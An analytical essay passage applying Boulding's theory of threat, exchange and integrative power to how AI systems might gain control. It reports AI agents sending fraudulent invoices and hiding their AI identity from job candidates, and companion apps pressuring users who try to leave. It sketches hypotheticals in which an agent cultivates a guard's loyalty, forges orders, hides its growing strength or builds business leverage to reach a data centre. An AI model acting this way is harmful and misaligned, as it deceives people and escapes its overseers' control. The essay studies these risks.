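Short tests with real money have gone much worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each model $300 and a computer and told it to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. One model, Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The company immediately cancelled the invoices, which were attempted fraud because the recipients would have got nothing for their money.

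Andon Labs ran a larger test at the end of November 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it didn't sell anything. One business listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* printed funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. Few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so this is weak evidence about what the models could do in a year.

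More time doesn't guarantee a profit, though. An AI agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm that makes fewer than ten sales on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

Agents have been more successful at hiring people, which requires a budget but not a profit. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* notes that Luna didn't tell some candidates it was an AI when it thought this would make them less likely to take the job. Those candidates could still turn down the job, but they lacked information that might have led them to.

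Luna's power over its staff was limited. It recommended dismissing someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its own attendance policy (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs also legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), so they don't depend on Luna for their income in the way Emerson's relation requires.

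An agent with poor business skills could still use exchange power in the access case. It needs only 5 units to spend, and it could get them from an owner who trusts it with a budget.

### Would an AI rather trade than conquer?

If an AI can get what it wants by trading, it may have little reason to use violence. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made this argument in a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). An AI with goals very different from ours could sell its labour, save the money and buy what it wanted, such as an enormous number of paperclips. War would use up resources, and a failed attempt could get the AI shut down. Other AIs would also have reason to fight back, because they wouldn't want a rival to control everything.

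Barnett objects that if powerful agents with different values always had an incentive to conquer each other, people would have tried it far more often than they have.

Boulding held a similar view about states. He thought wars of conquest had rarely benefited the conqueror, and he doubted that anyone had ever gone to war for oil, since it is cheaper to buy it, as Japan does. Trade may be cheaper than conquest, but only if the other side is willing to sell. In 1941, after the United States had cut off its oil supply, Japan itself went to war, partly to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

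Erich Grunewald replied to Barnett that early humans also stood to lose from violence, yet they were largely responsible for the Neanderthals' extinction. Barnett accepted that a more capable population sometimes replaces another, but denied that this happens by default.

*agi and war*, a reply to a similar argument by the economist Garett Jones, questions whether trade will stay so attractive. Most of the value of production now goes to human work, so a conqueror who killed the workers would destroy most of what would make the conquest worthwhile. If AIs could do nearly all of that work, people would have much less to offer them, and an exchange system, as Rapoport says, benefits only those who have something to exchange.

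The strongest reply applies even when both sides would gain from a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would struggle to make credible bargains, partly because the balance of power between them may shift. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100 units, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. If humans have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to them and 40 − 10 = 30 to the AI. A deal that gives humans 55 and the AI 45 is better for both.

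But suppose everyone expects the AI's chance of winning to rise to 80 per cent next year. Fighting will then be worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the AI, so it can reopen the deal and leave humans with no more than 30. If the AI can't commit in advance to keeping the deal, humans do better by fighting now for 50 than by accepting 55 and ending up with 30. War breaks out even though both sides would have preferred the original deal. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to hide its growing strength, which would make its promises even harder to trust.

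Barnett could answer that people face the same problem and solve it with contracts, courts and police. He expects AIs to live under laws too, with other AIs helping to resist anyone who tries to take over. This answer is reasonable as long as the enforcers are stronger than any AI or group of AIs that might break the laws, but the example describes what may happen when they no longer are.

Barnett's argument is also about violence rather than control. He accepts that AIs might lawfully come to own almost all the world's wealth, and he doesn't think that would be very bad in itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, worried that AIs that had taken over peacefully might decide humans were using too many resources, and then reduce people's rights and numbers by legal means.

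## Integrative power: loyalty, identity and love

Integrative power is the ability to get someone to act out of loyalty, respect, shared identity, love or a belief that the other party has the right to ask. An agent that can neither hurt a guard nor offer anything in return can still use this power by asking. The request fails if the guard has no regard for the agent, so the power depends on how the guard sees the agent before the conversation starts.

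### The parts of integrative power

In a lecture, *The United States Grants Economy*, Boulding (1969) coined the word "integree" to go with "economy". The word refers to the part of society based on status, identity, community, loyalty, love and trust, and their opposites.

Affection is the simplest form of integrative power. A guard who is fond of the agent wants it to do well and opens the door to help it. Boulding's own example was parenthood. He had five children to put through college and joked that their generation had no intention of supporting its parents in return.

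Respect doesn't require affection. The guard may find the agent tiresome but respect its judgement, because it has been right about every fault in the building for a year. Such respect is often limited to one subject, so a guard may trust the agent about cooling systems but not about who should be let in.

With shared identity, the guard thinks of the agent as one of "us". Rapoport describes love as an extension of the self, so that other people's gains and losses count as one's own. He says this needn't involve tender feelings. He doesn't love his arm as he loves his children, but an injury to it still hurts him. He also warns that extending the self to some people leaves others out, and that groups united this way can be more dangerous to each other than separate individuals. A guard who comes to see the agent as a teammate may start to see the owner as an outsider.

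Loyalty keeps a guard helping after other reasons to help have gone, such as when the friendship has cooled or somebody else has made a better offer. Rapoport observes that soldiers stay loyal to the comrades beside them long after they have stopped believing in God, country or leader. He thinks this is because they are loyal to particular people they know rather than to an idea.

People also comply because they believe someone has the right to ask. Boulding gave the example of his own audience, who stayed and listened to him because each side accepted the other's role, whether or not they liked him. Similarly, a guard may open the door for an AI system that the employer has put in charge of the site, without caring whether the system benefits. This acceptance, called legitimacy, also supports threats and exchange.

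In a passage from his 1989 book that Lloyd quotes, Boulding admits that integrative power is hard to quantify and calls it "elusive and multidimensional". One difficulty is that its parts have no common unit. We can express affection as the amount someone would give up for another person, but a belief in someone's right to ask works more like a rule that either applies or doesn't.

In his lecture, Boulding suggested measuring integrative ties by grants, which he defined as one-way transfers of things that people could have exchanged. If we knew how much everybody gave everybody else, clusters of giving would show where the ties were strong. But his definition of a grant includes taxes, which people pay largely under threat, so we would count some payments made under threat as signs of affection.

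### A scale from malevolence to benevolence

In *Perspectives on Violence*, Boulding quantifies affection by placing people's attitudes to each other on a scale from malevolence to benevolence. Benevolence means that A feels better off because B is better off. Selfishness is the zero point, and Boulding thought it was rather rare, because most of us feel at least mildly benevolent or malevolent towards the people we deal with.

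In the 1969 lecture, Boulding defined the rate of benevolence as how much one person will sacrifice to make another a dollar better off. Someone with a rate of 0.5 would give up to 50 cents. Malevolence has a negative rate. He put America's rate towards North Vietnam at about −4, because it was spending four dollars to do one dollar of damage. That example is doubtful, since a government may bomb a country to force concessions without enjoying the harm, and Boulding himself separated malevolence from threat.

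The scale applies to the access case. Let *b* be the guard's rate of benevolence towards the agent, *G* the agent's gain from getting in, and *c* the guard's loss from opening the door. The guard opens the door when *b* × *G* is greater than *c*. If access is worth 10 units to the agent, the guard opens the door when 10*b* is greater than *c*.

| Guard's rate of benevolence | How the guard counts the agent's gain of 10 | Result of opening, after the cost of 4 | Choice |
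|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −2 | −6 | Refuses |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | Refuses |
| 0.3 | 3 | −1 | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 5 | +1 | Opens |

A guard who weighs the agent's gain at one half counts it as 5, which is more than the guard's own loss of 4. The guard therefore opens the door without being paid or threatened, and feels 1 unit better off. The risk to the guard's job is unchanged, so someone who looked only at the guard's pay and prospects would record a loss of 4 units.

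The more the agent stands to gain, the less affection it needs from the guard. The guard's rate must be above 0.4 if the gain is 10, but only above 0.04 if the gain is 100. The agent has a reason to exaggerate its gain, because the guard's decision depends on how large the guard thinks that gain is. This differs from buying access, where the agent had a reason to hide how much the access was worth to it. A guard who believes that software can't be better or worse off will see no gain to weigh.

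The guard may care about other people too. Suppose the owner would lose 20 units if the agent got in, and the guard weighs the owner's losses at one tenth. This subtracts another 2 units from the value of opening the door, which becomes 5 − 4 − 2 = −1, so the guard keeps the door shut. Even weak loyalty to an employer can therefore outweigh much stronger affection for the agent if the employer has more to lose.

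This calculation models only affection. A guard who obeys because the agent has the right to give orders doesn't weigh the agent's gain. If that gain fell from 10 units to 1, the fond guard would count it as 0.5 and refuse, but the obedient guard would still open the door. We could add a term for how bad the guard would feel about disobeying, but we would have to set its size before seeing what the guard did. Otherwise the term could fit any choice, so it wouldn't predict anything.

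### Argument and deception

An agent can also get the guard to open the door by giving a good reason. Suppose it truthfully reports that an engineer has collapsed inside and shows the guard the camera picture. The guard opens the door to save the engineer, and would have done so for anyone who showed the same picture.

This is persuasion by argument, and none of Boulding's three formulas describes it. Unlike integrative power, a good argument works no matter who makes it. If the guard would have opened the door for a stranger who gave the same reasons, the argument was enough. Otherwise, the guard's regard for the agent made the difference. Often both matter, because people who can't check a claim tend to believe it when it comes from someone they trust.

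Deception can serve any of the three kinds of power. The agent might bluff about having the guard's letters, promise money it doesn't have, or forge an instruction from the head of security. The forgery relies on integrative power, because the guard complies out of respect for the head of security's position. But the agent is only borrowing that power, and could lose it if the guard phoned to check.

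Boulding was fairly optimistic that propaganda and other lies have limited power, because people can discover errors. He worried more about mixtures of truth and error, in which the true part helps the error survive. An agent that gives the guard real help while pretending to care would be offering such a mixture.

### Manufactured loyalty

Suppose the agent spends several months trying to make the guard loyal so that it can one day ask the guard to open the door. It learns what makes the guard feel understood, asks after the guard's children and keeps the guard company on night shifts. The guard's rate of benevolence rises from 0 to 0.5. Is this integrative power or an imitation of it?

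Boulding's formula refers only to B's reason for complying, and the guard's affection is real, so by his definition this is integrative power. People also cultivate loyalty on purpose, as armies do with recruits and missionaries do with possible converts. In a passage quoted in *Integrative Power*, Boulding describes conversion as a change of identity and says it becomes possible when people are dissatisfied with their place in life and doubt the institutions around them. He thought Christianity had spread under these conditions as the Roman gods lost their legitimacy. Excluding all deliberately encouraged loyalty would leave out much of what Boulding was trying to explain.

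Still, the guard wrongly thinks the agent was being kind, when it was preparing to make a request. The guard's loyalty is real, but the grounds for it may be false. One test is whether the guard would stay loyal after learning how and why the agent had encouraged the friendship. If not, the agent has got in by deceiving the guard about itself, much as it would with a forged instruction. If the guard would stay loyal anyway, it is harder to say what is false about the loyalty.

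The case of Rapoport's soldiers suggests that some manufactured loyalty would survive. The soldiers gradually lost their loyalty to things their superiors had told them to believe in, but kept the loyalty that grew out of shared danger. An agent that really helps the guard through difficult nights is building this more durable kind, whatever its motive.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest public display of loyalty to an AI model so far was for GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the older model. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. OpenAI permanently retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

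*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the August protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. Some users mourned it by name, including one who wrote of missing the chance to say goodbye to "Hugh", their "emotional support cryptid". But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people often exaggerate their feelings for an audience.

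Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covered a longer period, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 per cent the way it talked or the quality of its answers, and 29 per cent users' rights. A post could count under two headings. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to sort the posts. People who felt strongly were more likely to use the hashtag, so neither study shows how common such attachment is among ChatGPT users in general.

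Not all of this was integrative power. People who had built their work around GPT-4o depended on a supplier, which is a form of exchange power. Others objected to the way OpenAI had treated them. Lai found the language of rights in 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

Many users also knew what they were attached to. One user in Lai's sample wrote that GPT-4o was "not just LLM, code to me" (LLM stands for large language model). Knowing that a company had built and tuned the model didn't stop people from loving it, which complicates the idea of testing manufactured loyalty by revealing the truth.

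The campaign succeeded in August, when OpenAI reversed its decision, but failed in February, when Wu recorded even more posts. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that such attachment is a safety concern, because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement. Wu notes that an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in November 2025, meaning that it didn't behave as its developers intended. If so, the users who opposed its retirement were defending a model that OpenAI had good reason to withdraw.

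Both studies analysed users' posts rather than their conversations with GPT-4o, so they don't show whether the model encouraged the campaign. In Boulding's formula, A wants something and B does it for love. The protest shows that many people were ready to act as B, but it gives no evidence that the model was acting as A.

### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps come closer to the formula, because the software does ask for something. These apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and most make more money the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. For each app, GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations that ended with a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user talking, and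 the rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work on people. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The bot answered each person with one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

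| Bot's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |

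All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the ordinary goodbye did. But the appeal to the user's affection worked least well, and the most effective reply made people curious. Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain any reply's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages, because people stayed to tell the bot off. One participant wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol" when the bot pleaded that it needed them.

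Politeness also kept some people writing. The researchers read 250 of these conversations and classed 43 per cent of the participants as replying politely. One person, after the bot pretended to grab their arm, offered to come back after eight that evening. People seem to feel that they owe even a program a proper goodbye, and this sense of obligation is a weak form of integrative power.

The participants had known the bot for only 15 minutes, which may explain why its declaration of need failed. We therefore can't infer much about how the same plea would work after a year of daily conversation, but the result does suggest that asking for devotion too early backfires. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, and that needy and coercive language had the worst effects. An agent that wanted the guard's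 loyalty would do better to wait before asking for it.

### Deference in real conversations

Evidence about longer relationships has to come from ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, when a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs about reality, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

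Attachment and authority projection, two of the things they recorded, correspond closely to parts of integrative power. In severe cases of attachment, users said they didn't know who they were without the AI. Authority projection means that users treat the AI as entitled to direct them. Some called it "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that they submitted.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation was likely to distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that users had actually acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent, or about 1 in 5,600. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figure may be higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so.

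Among conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk, signs of actual harm were more common when attachment or authority projection was stronger. This fits the idea that regard for an AI makes people more willing to follow it, but doesn't prove it, because someone in the middle of a breakup may both become attached to a chatbot and act rashly without one causing the other. The ratings are also approximate. Over 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, and an error of one level matters a good deal when severe cases are so rare.

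Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful when the person ends up deceived or acting against their own values, but not in itself. Children defer to parents and patients to doctors, and some adults choose to let another person take charge. The same test offers another way to judge manufactured loyalty. A guard who opens the door out of friendship, but would be horrified on thinking it over, has acted against their own values even if the friendship was real.

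The study also suggests that training could make users loyal to an AI without anybody planning it. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. Developers have long trained models on people's ratings, so they might inadvertently reward behaviour that makes people defer to the AI.

### From attachment to control

These studies show that people become attached to AI systems, defend them in public and sometimes let them make personal decisions, but none shows an AI using attachment to gain control of anything. In the Claude conversations, it was often the user who wanted the script or the order, and Claude gained nothing from being obeyed.

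The case for expecting more rests on argument. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on an internet forum, argues that an AI could gain power through human helpers, since dictators have risen by winning followers and an AI could back many candidates at once. One commenter imagines a likeable AI that needn't be especially clever. Talented people grow attached to it, trust each other because they all trust it, and start to help it by improving its abilities, winning over a politician or discrediting its critics. Some might help without being asked, as GPT-4o's users did.

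Another commenter is more doubtful, arguing that AI may take longer to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics because humans evolved to influence one another. The commenter who imagined the likeable AI also concedes that the people with the most useful skills, such as young engineers and security experts, seem unusually resistant to falling for chatbots. This is only a personal impression, but it matters because an AI's chance of gaining control depends less on how many people love it than on whether any of them can give it useful access.

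An AI does have one advantage over human leaders. Rapoport thought that people can't really love strangers, so anyone who wants the loyalty of millions has to rely on ideology, which creates a more abstract bond. A chatbot can talk to each of those people every day and remember what they said, so it could seek from all of them the personal loyalty that soldiers in Rapoport's account felt for a few comrades.

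An AI that relied on loyalty would need very few successes. If 1 guard in 10,000 would open a door out of devotion to an AI, then 100 in a million would. If every door needed two guards to agree, and their loyalties were unrelated, the chance for any one door would fall to 1 in 100 million. But two guards who share a night shift may well be talking to the same AI agent, which could make both more likely to agree.

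## How the three kinds support and turn into one another

An AI system doesn't need to bribe or threaten a guard who takes its orders because the employer put it in charge. Vuong (1991), in *BOULDING, Kenneth E. Three Faces of Power*, a review in French, describes the book's much broader main thesis that integrative power matters most, because threats and economic power achieve little without legitimacy. If Boulding was right, an AI system that nobody accepted would struggle to control anything for long, whatever secrets or money it had.

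### The policeman and the bandit

A policeman and a bandit can make the same threat by pointing a gun at a driver and ordering them out of the car. *The Communication of Legitimacy* (Boulding, 1974) holds that legitimacy distinguishes the two, as it distinguishes a king from a pretender to the throne. Without legitimacy, Boulding argues, social relations become "one-shot jobs", single acts of violence or exchange with no continuing pattern. Because the policeman has legitimacy, he can return to the same road tomorrow and most drivers will stop for him again.

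The argument in this article and in Boulding's books has five steps:

1. Controlling anything for long takes many acts of compliance, not just one.
2. Threats can secure these only if most people would comply anyway, because nobody can punish everyone.
3. Exchange can secure them only if people accept each other's property rights.
4. Threats and exchange therefore both depend on legitimacy, which is part of integrative power.
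5. Integrative power can achieve a good deal without threats or exchange, so it matters most.

The claim about threats is the easiest to defend. Suppose a government makes one demand a year of each of a million people. Complying leaves a person 4 units worse off, and being punished leaves them 10 units worse off. The police can punish 10,000 people a year. If 10,000 people refuse, the police can punish them all, so each would do better to comply. If 100,000 refuse, the police can punish only one in ten. Refusing then brings an average loss of 1 unit, so everyone does better to refuse.

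At 25,000 refusals, the chance of punishment is 40 per cent, so the expected loss from refusing is 0.4 × 10 = 4 units, the same as the loss from complying. The threat therefore works only while people expect fewer than 2.5 per cent of the population to refuse. A government that most people accept can count on so few refusals, unlike a gang that has just seized the capital.

This may also partly explain why some things lose legitimacy quite suddenly, which puzzled Boulding in the 1985 book excerpted on Archive Reading Room. In the example, the government has the same police throughout, but its threat becomes nearly worthless if people start to expect 10 per cent to refuse instead of 1 per cent.

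Boulding's claim about exchange is weaker. He argues that people can't trade property unless they regard owning it as legitimate. His example is slavery, which lost its legitimacy when people stopped accepting that one person could own another. But ending slavery in the United States also took a civil war, and people buy and sell illegal drugs every day, though neither buyer nor seller has much legitimacy.

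In the access case, an agent can exchange without legitimacy, but legitimacy lowers the payment it has to offer. An agent with no authority has to offer the guard more than 4 units. If the owner has authorised the agent to enter, the guard no longer risks losing the job, and the loss from opening the door might fall to 0.5 units. A guard who still wanted payment would then accept 1 unit.

Boulding's conclusion depends most on the last step. If integrative power needed threats and exchange as much as they need it, none of the three would matter more than the others. Gleditsch recalls a passage in the 1989 book about the Jews, who survived as a people with very little military power because of their extraordinary solidarity. Boulding contrasts this with Israel, where he thought growing military power had arguably weakened the sense of community. The survival of the Jews is good evidence that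 solidarity can hold a group together without an army, but not that it can get outsiders to comply. The same history shows how little solidarity could do to stop governments intent on murder.

Boulding was less certain in 1985. He called legitimacy a good candidate for the one system that the rest of society depends on, but he wasn't sure anyone should look for such a system, because everything in society is so interrelated.

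### Whose acceptance matters

The political scientist Gene Sharp also thought that rulers depend on other people. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *The Politics of Nonviolent Action, Part 1* (1973) summarises his view that power comes from sources in society and people can cut these off by withdrawing their cooperation. According to *Gene Sharp, The politics of nonviolent action*, the people whose cooperation matters include officials, especially the police and military.

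Boulding reviewed Sharp's book in 1974 and, as Gleditsch reports, complained that it put far too much emphasis on threat power and too little on legitimacy. His criticism has some merit. Sharp explains what happens when people stop cooperating, but 25,000 people have to refuse at about the same time, and each would rather let others go first. Gleditsch found books like Sharp's less helpful on what moves people to act together. Shared identity is one thing that does, so integrative power can help overthrow a government as well as support it.

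Sharp's emphasis on the police and the military points to a gap in Boulding's thesis, because it suggests that a ruler may not need everyone's acceptance. Rapoport gives the example of Sparta, whose citizens organised their whole society around subjugating the helots, a large population of serfs. The system lasted for centuries without needing the helots' acceptance, because it was enough for the Spartans to accept one another. Rapoport adds that such societies stay rigid until they collapse completely. This supports Boulding's view that threat makes a poor foundation, but the collapse can take centuries.

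Even the people at the top may cooperate for reasons other than legitimacy. Gleditsch thinks the revolutions in Eastern Europe happened largely because opportunistic members of the elite changed sides once they believed socialist rule couldn't last. Many of them later regained political influence. They seem to have weighed what they could gain from each side, which is closer to exchange than to loyalty.

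### What the critics leave standing

Gleditsch's complaint about selected examples is particularly damaging here because legitimacy is easy to see in hindsight. If we call a government legitimate because it lasted and illegitimate because it fell, no case could count against the thesis. A fair test would measure acceptance beforehand, perhaps by how many people obey when nobody could catch them, and then compare governments with similar police forces. Boulding offers no such test. Gleditsch does credit him with foresight because his 1989 book argued that historians overrate war, just before the Cold War ended without any clear change in military strength. But this is a single case, and Gleditsch's own account of the elites who changed sides suggests another explanation for it.

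Rapoport doubts that anyone could test the scheme. He calls the three systems archetypes and says their terms lack operational definitions, which would tell a researcher what to measure. He thinks their value lies in directing attention to what is most important. He seems too pessimistic about testing parts of the scheme. Researchers could, for instance, estimate a person's rate of benevolence from their choices. Legitimacy is harder to measure, but they could at least compare how a guard responds to the same request with and without the owner's authorisation.

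Lloyd objects that Boulding doesn't separate what is true from what would be good. When Boulding writes that "the greatest of these is the hug", he could mean that integrative power achieves the most or that it is morally the best. He also thought the world was moving towards a more integrative society and welcomed this, so readers can't easily tell his forecast from his hopes. Integrative power can be effective without being morally good. Irenees mentions that even Hitler had some of it, and his followers' devotion made him more dangerous.

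Even if these criticisms are right, nobody can rule large numbers of people for long by threats alone unless a smaller group cooperates in making those threats, and acceptance by the wider population makes ruling much easier. Members of the smaller group may cooperate because they see the ruler as legitimate, but also for money or because they expect to be on the winning side. The need for cooperation therefore doesn't establish that integrative power always matters most.

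### Would an AI need people to cooperate?

The narrower claim still depends on a ruler working through people. An AI agent can do a lot online without help, but lasting control of anything physical still takes a great many people. They build chip factories and power stations, replace failed parts in data centres and guard the doors. Courts, banks and land registries decide whose claims to property count, and police officers and soldiers enforce those decisions.

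Machines could replace some of these people more easily than others, and the effect on power would depend on whom they replaced. A robot that repairs servers saves a technician's wages, while one that does a soldier's job also removes someone who might refuse an order. The Tsar fell in 1917 after soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds they were supposed to suppress, and an army of machines wouldn't have changed sides out of sympathy. Machines could also let a ruler punish more people, as the table shows for the earlier example of a million people.

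| People the ruler can punish in a year | Refusals at which the threat stops working | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 25% |
| 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

A ruler who could punish more than 400,000 people a year wouldn't need the population's acceptance. Even if everyone refused to obey, each person would face a more than 40 per cent chance of punishment and would do better to comply.

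The example leaves out what the ruler loses by punishing people. People in prison don't harvest crops or pay taxes, so a ruler who lives off their work couldn't sustain locking up 400,000 of them. That restraint would also weaken if machines did the work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, compares this with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments earn most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' labour and so have less reason to look after them. The paper predicts the same will happen when governments draw most of their revenue from AI.

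The comparison is useful, but *Position* overstates it by saying that most people in these states live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Their governments spend heavily on public jobs and subsidies, presumably because they still care whether citizens are content. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A government's source of income therefore affects but doesn't determine how it treats people, and having strong institutions beforehand seems to help.

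Oil states still need human soldiers. If machines replaced them too, the ruler would depend on the much smaller number of people who build, repair and instruct the machines. An AI that could do even these jobs would no longer need people to see it as legitimate, at least to stay in power. It might still need other AI systems to cooperate. If the systems running the robots had different goals, they would need some reason to obey whoever was in charge, and Boulding's question about what holds an organisation together would apply to machines as well.

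Until then, an AI has to win people over or deceive them, pay them, or frighten them, and what it gains with one kind of power can help it acquire another.

### From affection to a threat

Suppose an agent runs a companion app with a million users, and 5 per cent of them are fond enough of the agent to pay $10 a month. Attachment to chatbots is common enough to make this plausible. The subscriptions bring in $6 million a year. The agent spends the money on computers and uses them to offer cheap record-keeping and scheduling to several hundred businesses, including the company that owns the data centre.

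Each business signs up because it expects to gain. A few years later, all of them have scrapped their old systems and depend on the agent, like the hospital that gave up its own schedulers. The agent can now threaten to withdraw its service unless the data centre's owner lets it in. The owner gives in and tells the guard to open the door. The guard obeys because the owner has the right to give that order, and opening the door no longer puts the guard's job at risk.

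An investigator who interviewed the guard would hear only about a legitimate order. The owner would describe a threat, and the company's accounts would show an ordinary contract. To find out how the agent got the money for its computers, the investigator would have to question the users of the app, who had probably never heard of the data centre.

Each conversion can fail. The agent's users may leave if they learn how it spends their money, and that money legally belongs to whoever owns the app. The businesses can protect themselves by keeping a backup system or a second supplier. Making the threat also reduces goodwill, because other customers who hear about it will start looking for alternatives. The agent therefore has a reason not to state the threat while customers can work out what would happen if they refused.

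Conversions can run the other way too. Vuong argues that raw power becomes established authority by gaining legitimacy and writing its own advantages into the rules, which it can then pass on. Conquerors who become kings do this. In the access case, the owner might respond to the first threat by giving the agent permanent permission to enter. Next year's guard would find the permission in the rulebook and not know that it began with a threat.

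### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI tried to take it. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, the systems need people less, and people have less influence over them.

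The economy, the state and culture roughly match Boulding's exchange, threat and integrative power, if we put ordinary people in the position of A. Workers can exchange their labour for a wage, but they lose this power when machines do the job for less. Citizens can threaten to strike, withhold taxes or rebel, but those threats matter less to a government that runs on machines. Culture spreads the beliefs and loyalties that make people care about one another, and AI systems may come to produce most of it. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, picks out one of its points as especially good: until now, a culture that left its members unable to work or survive tended to die out, but much more harmful cultures could last if the economy no longer needs people.

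The match is only approximate, because states also need legitimacy and people influence companies by threatening boycotts. Still, it helps explain why Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for political influence, and the resulting laws may let them automate more. People who see machines making most decisions may come to regard human judgement as slow and risky, and hand over more decisions.

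No single agent has to plan this. A company automates because its competitors do, and a ministry follows because the new system is cheaper. Boulding's formulas describe the kinds of power that people lose here, but not how an AI gains power, since nobody has to make demands on anyone.

Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If the teams that defer most to their assistants do best, competition could encourage people to give up their own judgement while their employers still need them.

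### Would anyone keep control?

The main objection, from the notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that some people would keep their power. Wages may disappear, but people would still own the companies, land and computers. All income would go to these owners if AIs earned nothing, and if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. The leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies could ask their AI systems for warnings about loss of control, and would have strong reasons to act on them. The notes conclude that extreme concentration of power among a few people is about ten times more likely than a future in which everyone loses power even though AI systems are aligned.

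This objection offers most people little reassurance, since they would lose their influence either way. But it does point to a weakness in the argument that all of humanity would lose control, because the paper has little on how the last few powerful people would lose it.

Defenders can reply that competition would force even those people to give up control. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One lets AI make every decision and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 20 per cent because they slow it down. The second company's share of their combined size falls from half to about 17 per cent after twenty years and about 4 per cent after forty. If keeping people in charge had instead reduced the company's size by 5 per cent once, with equal growth afterwards, its share would still be almost 49 per cent.

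Much therefore depends on whether keeping humans in control sets a company back once or continually. An aligned AI could run a company at full speed and still let its owners decide how to spend the profits, so the setback could be small. But owners would need to check that each new model was aligned, and a competitor that skipped the checks could keep gaining ground. Governments could require every company to do the checks, but rival countries would then face the same choice about whether to skip them.

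Boulding's point about property suggests another reply to the objection. Owners keep their wealth only as long as courts, banks and police recognise their claims to it. If AI systems ran all of these, owners who contributed nothing would depend on those systems to keep recognising their claims. Aligned systems would do so, which makes the objection strong if alignment is reliable and lasting, but much weaker if systems can drift from their owners' intentions unnoticed.

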